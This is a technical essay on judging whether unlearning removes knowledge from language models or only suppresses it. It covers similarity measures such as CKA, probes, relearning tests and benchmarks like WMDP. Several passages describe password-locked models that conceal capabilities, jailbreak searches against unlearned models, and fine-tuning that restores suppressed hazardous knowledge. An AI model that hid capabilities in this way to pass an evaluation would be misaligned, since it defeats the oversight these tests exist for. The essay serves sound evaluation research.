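# Whether similar internal representations show that a model has forgotten knowledge

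## What it would mean for a model to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned specified knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in it to the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which experts and policymakers have hoped to honour through unlearning since about 2016. Developers of large language models now also want to use it to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. It is hard to check whether unlearning worked, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the knowledge. Some evaluators therefore look for proof in the numbers the model computes between the question and the reply.

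*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method and tested it on Zephyr-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model scored 65.5% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that borders on hazardous. Afterwards it scored 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only a point and a half. Li and colleagues also trained probes, small models that try to predict the right answer from the model's internal numbers, and these did only slightly better than guessing. Finally, they ran an automated jailbreak search on a larger model, Yi-34B, with one prompt from each of two domains. The search jailbroke the original in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

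They concluded that the method does more than mask the information. An evaluator who has to approve such a model must decide whether that conclusion is justified. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the model even though multiple-choice questions and a simple probe fail to detect it.

### Outputs, hidden states and weights

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B, and each layer adds information from the other tokens and from its own weights. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they don't change with the input. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and it exists only while the model processes that input. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for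 every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the output.

Knowledge can be present in one of these places and absent from another. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B models that had unlearned a set of news articles in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three models, each treated with a different unlearning method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The correct year is 2005, and a decoder trained on the hidden states of layer 28, three layers before the end, returned 2005 for all three.

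The gap between hidden states and weights is harder to see, because nobody can read a fact directly off the weights. A hidden state reflects only what the current input draws out of the weights. If unlearning scrambles the vector at an early layer, the later layers receive input they cannot use, and what they would have contributed to the answer never appears, although their weights have not changed. A probe then finds nothing, yet repairing the early layer could bring the answer back. This could be true of Zephyr, since the method of Li and colleagues adjusts weights in only three adjacent layers. Unless the biology knowledge was stored in those three, much of it should still be in place.

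Evaluators examine the weights indirectly with a relearning test. They fine-tune the unlearned model (train it a little further) and measure how much of the lost knowledge returns and how fast.

### Removal, suppression and concealment

Removal means that the knowledge is in neither the hidden states nor the weights, so the model would need as much training to relearn it as a model that never had it. Suppression means that the knowledge remains in the model but training has stopped it from reaching the output. Concealment means that the model withholds knowledge it can still use, either because someone trained or prompted it to or as part of its own strategy. Researchers build models that conceal knowledge, such as "password-locked" models, which answer badly unless the prompt contains a password.

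| | Output | Probe for the answer | Relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Chance or an informed guess, under any prompt | No better than on a model that never had the knowledge | As slow as teaching a model that never had it |
| Suppression | Wrong, empty or garbled; unusual prompts sometimes recover the answer | Above chance if the block lies late in the model, possibly at chance if it lies early | Fast recovery |
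| Concealment | Wrong until the right prompt, password or trigger arrives | Usually well above chance | Fast recovery |

Ordinary test scores cannot distinguish the three cases. A probe that reads the answer well above chance rules out removal, but a probe at chance, as with Zephyr, leaves suppression possible. Relearning separates removal from suppression more clearly, provided we know how fast a model without the knowledge learns the same material. One version of the test fine-tunes the model on harmless text that does not contain the target. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal result as no recovery in a model retrained without the target. In unlearned models, such text often does restore the target.

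Other writers use "removal" and "suppression" differently. For Bogen and colleagues, removal concerns the effect of particular training data, and suppression covers anything that keeps content out of the outputs, including a filter outside the model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or only suppress it. Suppression methods may act on the input, the hidden state or the output scores. The intention is a poor guide to what a method achieves, since a method meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

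*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) separates concealment from erasure by whether an evaluator can recover a capability without changing the model's weights. If a prompt, password or trigger brings the capability back, it was concealed, and if none does, Dingeto calls it erased. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the later form of Li and colleagues' method, counts as erasure on this test, although Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what it removed. If fine-tuning restores knowledge quickly, that knowledge was suppressed, even if no prompt could recover it.

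### What counts as never having learned

Unlearning experiments use two bodies of text. The forget set holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds data on which the model should stay the same. When the forget set is an exact subset of the training data, the standard to aim for is a model trained from scratch on everything else. This reference model, never trained on the forget set, shows what a model without the knowledge looks like. Much of the literature calls retraining the "gold standard", a phrase that Bogen and colleagues keep in quotation marks. They point out that retraining is enormously expensive and that removing documents doesn't guarantee removing the ideas in them. For example, a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still be able to draw something very like him.

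The three benchmarks that matter most here differ in whether they supply such a reference.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned models on all 200, then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are invented, it is easy to make a model that never saw the ones to be forgotten. A statistical test compares that model with the unlearned model on a "truth ratio", the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one.

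*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores a model on six criteria: no verbatim recall, no recall of facts, no sign that the text was ever in the training data, intact performance elsewhere, stability as the forget set grows, and stability as unlearning requests accumulate. For the third criterion, it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one.

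WMDP has 4,157 questions by the paper's count, from specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. The biology forget set consists of the research papers behind the questions, and the usual retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this arrangement.

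WMDP has no never-trained reference model, because nobody can list every document from which a web-trained model learned virology. The nearest substitute required pretraining from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports on models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and some on text without the documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of biothreat vocabulary. The stricter of its filters removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Researchers can use these pairs to study how a model behaves when it has been kept from the subject, at least at a modest scale, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

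### Three comparisons that share a name

Papers on unlearning speak of "similar representations" in three different situations, and a high similarity means something else in each.

An evaluator may run hazardous and benign inputs through one model, compare the hidden states, and take high similarity as a sign of forgetting. A model with no special knowledge of pathogens, on this reasoning, should process a question about them much as it processes any other. But researchers disagree about whether similarity or distance indicates forgetting. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains a model to forget everything outside a chosen domain, in this case medicine, and plots the final-layer hidden states of harmful, medical and general prompts on a two-dimensional map. The harmful prompts lie far from the medical ones, and the paper gives that distance as the reason the model forgets them reliably. The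 comparison also depends heavily on the choice of benign text. Li and colleagues preferred Wikitext as a retain set because text closer to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it had just unlearned. Their unlearned Zephyr model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its introductory virology. Hazardous biology may resemble a harmless virology lecture much more than an encyclopaedia article, so a similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of benign text the evaluator used.

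Another study may run the same input through the model before and after unlearning. High similarity here suggests that nothing was removed. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, argue that accuracy can collapse while the hidden states stay largely intact, and that brief fine-tuning then restores the accuracy. Conversely, *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) treats a large shift in the hidden states as evidence that the model has done more than learn to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states shifted 5.9 times as far on prompts about the forgotten subject as on benign prompts. This shows that the change was targeted, but hidden states can shift a long way without the model losing any knowledge.

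Testing whether a model has forgotten something requires comparing it with a model that never learned it, and in this comparison high similarity is evidence of forgetting. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, could do this because they worked with small image classifiers. They trained ten networks from scratch without one class of images, then compared them with networks that had been made to unlearn that class. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how alike two sets of hidden states are in their pattern of pairwise similarities. On images of the missing class, another network trained without it had an average similarity of 0.800 to the ten, below 1 because training involves chance. The original network, which had learned the class, scored 0.580. An unlearning method called SSD reduced accuracy on the class to 0% but raised similarity only to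 0.603. Another method, SCRUB, also reduced accuracy to 0%, but similarity fell to 0.517, so the network's hidden states were less like those of networks never trained on the class than they had been before unlearning. Yong and colleagues conclude that a clear mismatch counts against an unlearning method, but they do not treat a match as proof of complete forgetting.

Standard CKA requires the same inputs in both sets, in the same order, so it suits the two comparisons between models. Studies that compare hazardous with benign inputs have to use another measure, such as distances, angles or a classifier, so their results are not on the same scale as CKA scores.

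If removal succeeded, the model should differ from the original model on the forget set and resemble one that was never trained on it. The definition doesn't specify how the model's hidden states on hazardous text should compare with those on benign text. That comparison depends on how a model without the hazardous knowledge processes hazardous text.

### Topic and answer

One WMDP question asks which mutations arose when H5N1 influenza spread through the air in a mammal model. A reader with no idea of the answer can still tell that the question concerns virology and is probably sensitive. Similarly, a model's hidden states can carry two separate pieces of information, that the topic is hazardous and which of the four options is right. Researchers can probe for either one, but a result from one probe is little evidence about the other.

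The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues lack knowledge of hazardous biology but can use it when a prompt supplies it, so they evidently read such text with some competence. A model can therefore recognize a topic without knowing the answers to questions about it. If an unlearned model really cannot distinguish virology from cookery, it behaves differently from a model that was never trained on the hazardous material. That difference may come from damage to how the model processes the topic, with the facts still in its weights.

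Secrecy is another reason to make forgotten and ordinary inputs look alike. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that works out which prompts a developer targeted for forgetting. It sends repeated queries and looks for telltale refusals, without needing the suppressed answers or the hidden states. The recommended defence is to make forgotten and ordinary inputs harder to tell apart. This matters to a patient who asked a hospital to delete a record, because the record's existence may itself be the secret. However, a model can hide which prompts were targeted while keeping all its knowledge.

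### The dispute over the word

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) attribute much of this confusion to researchers calling too many things unlearning. They would reserve the term for deleting a precisely specified forget set, and would judge success only by whether the result is indistinguishable, at least approximately, from a model trained without that data. Because training is random, this criterion compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact when the unlearned models have the same distribution as the retrained ones, and approximate when a stated distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance. Researchers may measure that distance in the weights or in behaviour, but the comparison is always with models retrained without the forget set.

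By this standard, WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, and methods that distort hidden states, such as Li and colleagues', amount to obfuscation. The gibberish from Yi-34B fits the obfuscation label, because a model that had never studied the subject would be more likely to write fluent sentences that are wrong. Yoon and colleagues illustrate what the looser usage misses with the example of a company that trains a model on another firm's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and then has to make the model unlearn them. If the model refuses those problems but keeps the general skill it gained from them, the company keeps most of the benefit of the data.

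They also fairly present the opposing view that, in many deployments, the harm lies in exposure, so a system that reliably does not answer is enough. They accept this goal as legitimate and often sufficient, and ask only that it be called something else. They do not think it is enough when forgetting has to survive further changes to the model. If nobody can retrain a frontier model for every request, as critics complain, they say a paper should state and defend a proxy or claim less.

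However, their own criterion does not fit hazardous knowledge well. They grant that a retrained model may still answer a "forgotten" question if the same information appears elsewhere in the remaining data, and they count that as correct unlearning. This is right for a deletion request, but a developer worried about pathogens would then have a model that counts as perfectly unlearned and is as dangerous as before. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can delete a particular paper from a dataset, but knowledge of how to synthesise a toxic molecule is a pattern that a model may assemble from many sources. For safety, the never-trained reference should be a model without the knowledge, whichever documents must be left out of its training data to achieve that.

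Whether it is enough for a model not to answer depends largely on who holds the weights. Li and colleagues had in mind closed models, which users reach only through a provider's interface. In that setting, suppression may work well as long as the provider controls any fine-tuning. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering.

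## What similarity can and cannot prove in theory

The similarity of two sets of hidden states depends on the formula an evaluator picks. Cosine similarity and CKA are two common choices, and every formula discards some differences between the states.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. The dot product in the numerator adds up the products of matching coordinates, so a few large coordinates can determine the score almost regardless of the small ones.

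Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks or layers. An evaluator runs the same $n$ inputs through both, writes the hidden states as the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtracts each column's mean. Multiplying every row of $X$ by every other row gives an $n \times n$ table of which inputs the first network treats as alike, and $Y$ gives a second table. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, which simplifies to

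$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Rotating all the hidden states, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because two networks can learn the same features and spread them over different neurons. They compared CKA with other similarity measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using each measure to match a layer in one network with its counterpart in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for older measures based on canonical correlation.

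A CKA score of exactly 1 proves that one set of hidden states is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, apart from a constant shift. Anyone who can decode an answer from the first set can therefore decode it from the second by reversing these changes. The model itself may be unable to do so, because its later layers are fitted to one orientation. A rotation in the middle of the network could ruin the output while leaving CKA at 1 and all the knowledge in place.

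### Nearly identical vectors that a threshold can separate

Scores slightly below 1 carry no such guarantee. Suppose a hidden state is (10, 0.1) when the correct answer is "yes" and (10, −0.1) when it is "no". The cosine similarity between the two is 99.99/100.01, or about 0.9998. Even if random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each coordinate, the sign of the second coordinate still gives the answer with practically no errors, because the noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to flip it.

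CKA would do better on these numbers because it subtracts the column means, which removes the constant 10. But suppose the first coordinate also varies from input to input, for reasons unrelated to the answer, with a standard deviation of 1. Its variance is then a hundred times that of the second coordinate. If the second coordinate is erased, CKA between the hidden states before and after is $1/\sqrt{1+0.01^2}$, or 0.99995, even though that layer no longer contains any information about the answer. An evaluator couldn't tell from this score whether anything had been erased.

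The cause is a weighting that Kornblith and colleagues chose deliberately. Principal components are the directions along which hidden states vary, ranked by variance. CKA compares each component of $X$ with each component of $Y$ and weights the pair by the product of their variances. Kornblith and colleagues observed that high-variance components are consistent between networks with different starting weights, which makes them a sensible basis for matching layers. But a single fact could easily be stored in a low-variance component. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that disturbing one component affects CKA in proportion to the square of its variance, while the effect on a related measure is proportional to the variance itself.

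*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) shows more generally that if an intervention changes the hidden states by a small matrix $E$, CKA falls by at most about $2\|E\|_F^2/\|X^{\top}X\|_F$, so halving the change cuts this limit to a quarter. *POUR* (2025), which uses CKA to assess its own unlearning method, treats this stability as an advantage and lists "local unlearning updates" among the distortions that barely move the score. But the stability is a drawback for an evaluator testing whether such an update removed anything.

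Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much they could delete from the representations of a real language model, BERT, before the similarity measure CKA detected the change. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, and trained a probe to classify the sentiment of sentences from what remained. They counted a change as detected once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models with different random starting weights. CKA didn't detect the change until they had deleted 97% of the components, by which point probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar test on an image network, where CKA didn't detect the change until an average of 99% of the components had been deleted.

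Other measures have different faults. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, reached the threshold at about 85% of components and 70% accuracy. A weighted form of canonical correlation reached it at about 55% and 75%. However, this weighted form gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two differently initialised BERT models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of a single model. A measure this sensitive to random starting weights would also show large differences between two models that both lack the knowledge.

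### Low scores and inflated scores

Low similarity doesn't prove that knowledge has gone, either. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when part of a set of hidden states stays still and the rest moves together in one direction. Let $A$ be the part that stays, and $\rho$ its share of the points, at most one half. As the distance grows, CKA between the original set and the shifted one approaches

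$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}[x]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[\|x\|^2]}\cdot\sqrt{d(X)}$$

where $d(X)$ estimates how many directions the hidden states effectively occupy. The later factors are usually small, so the first one dominates, and moving a single outlier among tens of thousands of points can push CKA close to zero.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They moved some hidden states in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted set with more than 90% accuracy. RMU makes a roughly similar change, since it pushes the hidden states of hazardous text toward one fixed vector and is designed to leave other states unchanged. On a mixture of hazardous and ordinary text, this shift alone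 could produce a low CKA between the model before RMU and the model after it, whether or not the hazardous states still differed from each other in ways that revealed the answers. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that random noise can also produce a low CKA between hidden states that are otherwise identical.

A network can also be trained to have almost any CKA score. Davari and colleagues fine-tuned the image network to keep its outputs while raising or lowering CKA between its layers. Accuracy started at 85.9% and ended at 85.5% when they maximised similarity between all layers, and at 85.4% when they minimised it. They also produced networks whose layer-by-layer CKA charts looked like a Christmas tree or a carrot. They didn't specify how the optimiser should change CKA. In one network they examined, it had moved a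 group of points from a single class away from all the others, much as the theory suggests. They do not want to discredit linear CKA, and accept that some of these shifts may not occur in many applications. They advise the most caution when the way a model was produced is unknown or uncontrolled, which is often the case for an outside auditor.

A simpler error is that small samples inflate CKA scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses how standard CKA drifts toward 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of features grows relative to the number of inputs. For two matrices of independent Gaussian noise with $n$ inputs and $p$ features each, the expected score is about $1/(1+n/p)$. With 400 questions about twenty TOFU authors and the 4,096 features of a Llama-2-7B hidden state, pure noise would score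 about 0.91. Real hidden states occupy fewer directions than noise does, so the inflation is smaller, but a raw CKA of 0.9 on a few hundred prompts is still weak evidence of similarity. A corrected version of CKA leaves out each input's product with itself, and its scores can range from −1 to 1.

Even with enough data, the choice of layer matters. Davari and colleagues compared a network that had learned to classify images with two others, one trained on random labels and one untrained. In the early layers, CKA was relatively high in both comparisons, although the features were drastically different and not equally useful. Similarity to a never-trained reference is therefore little evidence of forgetting at a layer where the original model, which still has the knowledge, is just as similar to that reference.

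### A gate in front of the facts

Even a perfect measure of similarity would miss knowledge that remains only in the weights. Suppose a small network stores the answers to 100 hazardous questions as the columns of a matrix $M$. Question $i$ selects column $m_i$, which then passes through a gate:

$$h=(1-az)\,m_i$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an earlier layer has classified the question as hazardous and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is a single trained parameter. With $a=0$ the answer passes through. Suppose unlearning changes only $a$, from 0 to 1, and no path bypasses the gate. Then $h$ is a vector of zeros for all 100 questions, so the later hidden states are identical and no probe on them, however powerful, can beat chance. Yet $M$ still holds all 100 facts, and setting $a$ back to 0 restores the answers.

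A probe placed before the gate would find $m_i$. But a designer could move the gate one step earlier, so that it stops a hazardous question from selecting a column. The network would then never compute the answer, so a search through every layer would not find it.

Fine-tuning, however, can distinguish a shut gate from an empty $M$. While the gate is shut, it multiplies the contribution of $M$ by zero, so the gradient for $M$ (the direction in which training would adjust it) is also zero, but the gradient for $a$ is not. Training on one of the 100 questions therefore begins by opening the gate, which restores the answers to the other 99. The training data contained only one answer, so the others must already have been in the weights. A network with an empty $M$ would have to learn each answer separately.

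Real unlearning methods change many weights, and few networks are likely to contain such a clean switch. The example shows only that a model's weights can still hold the answer when its hidden states do not. The gate suppresses the answer by making the hidden states very different from the original model's, but suppression can also leave them nearly the same. The collapses in accuracy that Xu and colleagues describe, for example, can come from small changes near the final token scores.

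### A theorem about the last step

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue formally that a model can hide an answer at the last step. Let $C$ be the prompt and the text produced so far, and $R$ the final hidden state. The decoder, a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, turns $R$ into token scores $WR+b$. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities, from which the model samples the next token, $Z$. The sensitive variable $S$ is the content of the correct response.

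Adding the same number to every token score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Reisizadeh and colleagues use this to define an insensitive direction. A unit vector $v$ is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving $R$ one unit along $v$ adds a common constant to all the scores, plus a discrepancy of at most $\varepsilon$ on each. They then split the hidden state into parts:

$$R=r_0+(\mu_S+\zeta)\,v+\xi$$

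The average hidden state is $r_0$, and $\mu_S$ is the average displacement along $v$ for a given value of $S$. The term $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. They assume that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both $C$ and $S$, and that $\zeta$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$. Their Theorem 1 then gives two bounds:

$$I(S;R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

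The symbol $I$ denotes mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out $\mu_S$ is, and equals $e^{2h}/(2\pi e)$, where $h$ is its differential entropy (the version of entropy for continuous variables). The first bound depends on the layers that produce $R$, and the second depends on the decoder. When $\varepsilon=0$, the output contains no information about $S$ beyond what the context already gives, however much the hidden state contains. The pair (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) is an example if the decoder gives the second coordinate no weight.

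The theorem assumes that an insensitive direction carries $S$, but doesn't show that any unlearning method creates such a direction. In Llama-2-7B, $W$ has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so there may be no direction with $\varepsilon$ exactly zero. Whether existing methods leave answers in nearly insensitive directions is an empirical question, which Reisizadeh and colleagues investigate by training decoders on the hidden states.

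The lower bound also appears to be uninformative when $S$ takes discrete values, such as a year or one of four options. Then $\mu_S$ is discrete too, its differential entropy is minus infinity and its entropy power is zero, so the bound reduces to $I(S;R)\ge 0$. In the two-vector example, the bound is zero even though the hidden state carries almost exactly one bit about the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues define $S$ as a function of the response, which is a finite string of tokens, so $S$ has discrete values, although they mention that researchers often represent meaning in continuous spaces.

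The assumptions also contradict each other. In the set-up, the network computes $R$ from $C$ deterministically, so $C$ and $S$ fully determine $\zeta$. It can be independent of them only if it is constant, which contradicts $\tau^2>0$. Also, once $C$ is known, $Z$ depends only on random sampling, so $I(S;Z\mid C)$ is zero whatever $\varepsilon$ is.

Both faults look fixable. For discrete $S$, a direct calculation like the one-bit example can replace the first bound. For the second, we can drop $C$, treat variation between prompts as the noise, and assume only that this noise is independent of $S$. The same proof then gives $I(S;Z)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$. The repaired version still assumes that every trace of the answer lies along $v$, which is a strong assumption for a real model. But it supports the qualitative point that a hidden state can contain information about the answer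 even when the output doesn't reveal it.

### Why mutual information is a poor measure of knowledge

Even a sound lower bound on $I(S;R)$ would not show that a model had retained any knowledge. A WMDP question has one correct option, so its text determines the answer. Any hidden state from which the text could in principle be reconstructed also determines the answer, and $I(S;R)$ is then as high as it can be. This is true of a model that never saw a virology paper, and even of a network with random weights, as long as different questions produce different hidden states.

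Learning can't raise $I(S;R)$ either, because the model computes $R$ from the question, and processing can't add Shannon information about the answer that the question lacked. By this measure, a model that has read the whole literature has no advantage over one that has only stored the question. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information for comparing networks for a related reason: in a fully invertible network, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input. To drive $I(S;R)$ to zero, a developer would have to make the model unable to distinguish questions with different answers, which even a never-trained model can do.

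What matters is how much a decoder with limited powers can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise and motivates it with intercepted military messages. If the messages are encrypted, they have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the cipher. The definition fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted decoders and sets

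$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to S)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(S)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(S\mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S\mid R)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any decoder in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve given $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $R$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder assigns to the right answer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

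Computation can increase usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decryption, since a decrypted message has more usable information than the encrypted one. A model that knows virology does something similar when it turns a question into a hidden state that lets a simple decoder get an answer it couldn't get from the question text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to hidden states and adds a conditional form, which counts only what a decoder gains beyond some other variable. If that variable is the question text, the conditional form roughly measures how much easier the model has made it to find the answer, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

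The result depends heavily on the decoder family $\mathcal{V}$. If the family is too weak, it misses answers encoded in a complicated way. If it is strong enough to include a decoder that already knows virology, that decoder can answer from the question alone, and the score reflects the decoder's own knowledge. Using the same family on a never-trained reference gives a baseline for both errors. No choice of $\mathcal{V}$ can detect the gate, because the hidden states behind it always have zero usable information.

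### What a guarantee against linear probes covers

For linear decoders there is an exact result. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, describe a formula that edits hidden states so that no linear probe can do better at predicting a chosen label than always giving the same best guess. "Better" refers to average loss, for any convex loss function, which includes the cross-entropy loss that researchers normally use to train probes. The condition behind the guarantee is simple. It holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the label:

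$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid S=s]=\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{for every } s$$

LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible change to the hidden states, measured by mean squared distance. In the two-vector example, if the first coordinate is unrelated to the answer, LEACE removes the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged. This removes all the information about the answer, but raises the cosine between the "yes" and "no" averages only from 0.9998 to 1.

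Two distributions can have the same average and still differ. Suppose a hidden state consists of one number. For "yes" it is always 0, and for "no" it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives the same output for every input. But a rule that answers "no" below −0.5 and "yes" above it is right 95% of the time when the two answers are equally common. LEACE's guarantee is about loss, so it does not rule out high accuracy from a simple threshold. Nonlinear decoders can use many more differences between the distributions, including differences in spread.

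A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they can make an answer linearly readable again after an edit at one layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply the erasure at every layer in turn. The guarantee still covers only one label and one distribution of inputs. Erasing the topic need not erase the answer, and averages that match on one set of questions may differ on another. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the weights contain or how quickly fine-tuning could restore the label.

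A linear probe at chance, such as the one Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr, shows only that one training run failed to find a useful linear rule on a finite sample. LEACE supports the stronger claim that no linear rule would lower the loss on the distribution LEACE was fitted to.

### When similarity would be strong evidence

A convincing test would use several reference models never trained on the forget set, as Yong and colleagues did, and require the unlearned model to be about as close to them on that set as they are to one another. To confirm that the similarity measure can detect the knowledge, the evaluator would first check that it places the original model well outside the group and that it changes when someone deletes a direction known to carry the answer. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that CKA alone will often fail the second check, and Davari and colleagues recommend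 using several measures together.

The inputs should also cover more than the benchmark's own wording. A gate that closes on a standard multiple-choice question may stay open for a paraphrase, a translation or an attacker's optimised prompt. Nobody should have trained the model to score well on the similarity measure, because similarity scores are easy to change without changing behaviour.

If the hidden states matched those of a reference on every input, the outputs would match too, given the same decoder. That would be enough for safety in a closed model, but not in one with published weights. The gate in the earlier example gave itself away by producing zeros, which a never-trained model would not do. A subtler gate could produce

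$$h=(1-a)\,m_i+a\,r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the hidden state that a never-trained model would compute for question $i$. With $a=1$ the match is perfect. CKA is 1, and every decoder extracts exactly as much as it would from the reference. Setting $a$ to 0 still restores all 100 answers.

No measurement of hidden states with the weights held fixed can rule out that the knowledge is suppressed but still in the weights. An evaluator has to add a relearning test, which gives the unlearned model and the reference models the same fine-tuning and compares them again at each step. If training on one example from the forget set restores answers to 99 others in the unlearned model but in none of the reference models, the knowledge was only suppressed, despite the earlier match. If the models stay alike through fine-tuning on varied data and at varied learning rates, their similarity is also evidence about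 the weights.

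## Comparing the same model before and after unlearning

Few developers have a reference model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten, but they all have the model from before unlearning. They can run the same text through the old and new versions and measure how far the hidden states have moved. In theory, neither a small movement nor a large one shows whether the model has forgotten, but small movements might still accompany retained knowledge in practice. To look for this pattern, Xu and colleagues made several models unlearn text, measured the movement, and then fine-tuned the models to see what came back.

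### One deletion request or a hundred

The main model was Yi-6B, which has six billion parameters, and the forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. A harder task was to make Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems. The experiments used six unlearning methods from three families. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the forget text becomes less probable. Two variants also protect the retain set, either by training on it normally or by keeping the model's predictions on it close to the original's. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget text as a rejected answer and penalises the model for giving it a high probability. It has one variant that also protects the retain set. The third family has one method, which trains the model on the forget text with random labels.

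Xu and colleagues made a single deletion request in some runs and between 6 and 100 in others, applying each request to the model produced by the previous one. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

Each run ended with a relearning phase, a brief fine-tuning on about as much text as the forget set contained. The main experiments used the forget set itself, and others used text from the retain set or unrelated data. Because the forget set is running text, "accuracy" on it presumably means how often the model predicts the next token correctly.

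### Four measures of movement

Xu and colleagues compared the models with four measures, computed layer by layer.

- PCA similarity takes the direction along which a layer's hidden states vary most, before and after unlearning, and gives the cosine between the two directions.
- PCA shift uses the original model's two highest-variance directions as fixed axes and records how far the average hidden state moves along them.
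- CKA is the standard version, without the correction for small samples.
- Fisher information concerns the weights. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to a text, so a high value means that a small change to that weight would alter the predictions a lot.

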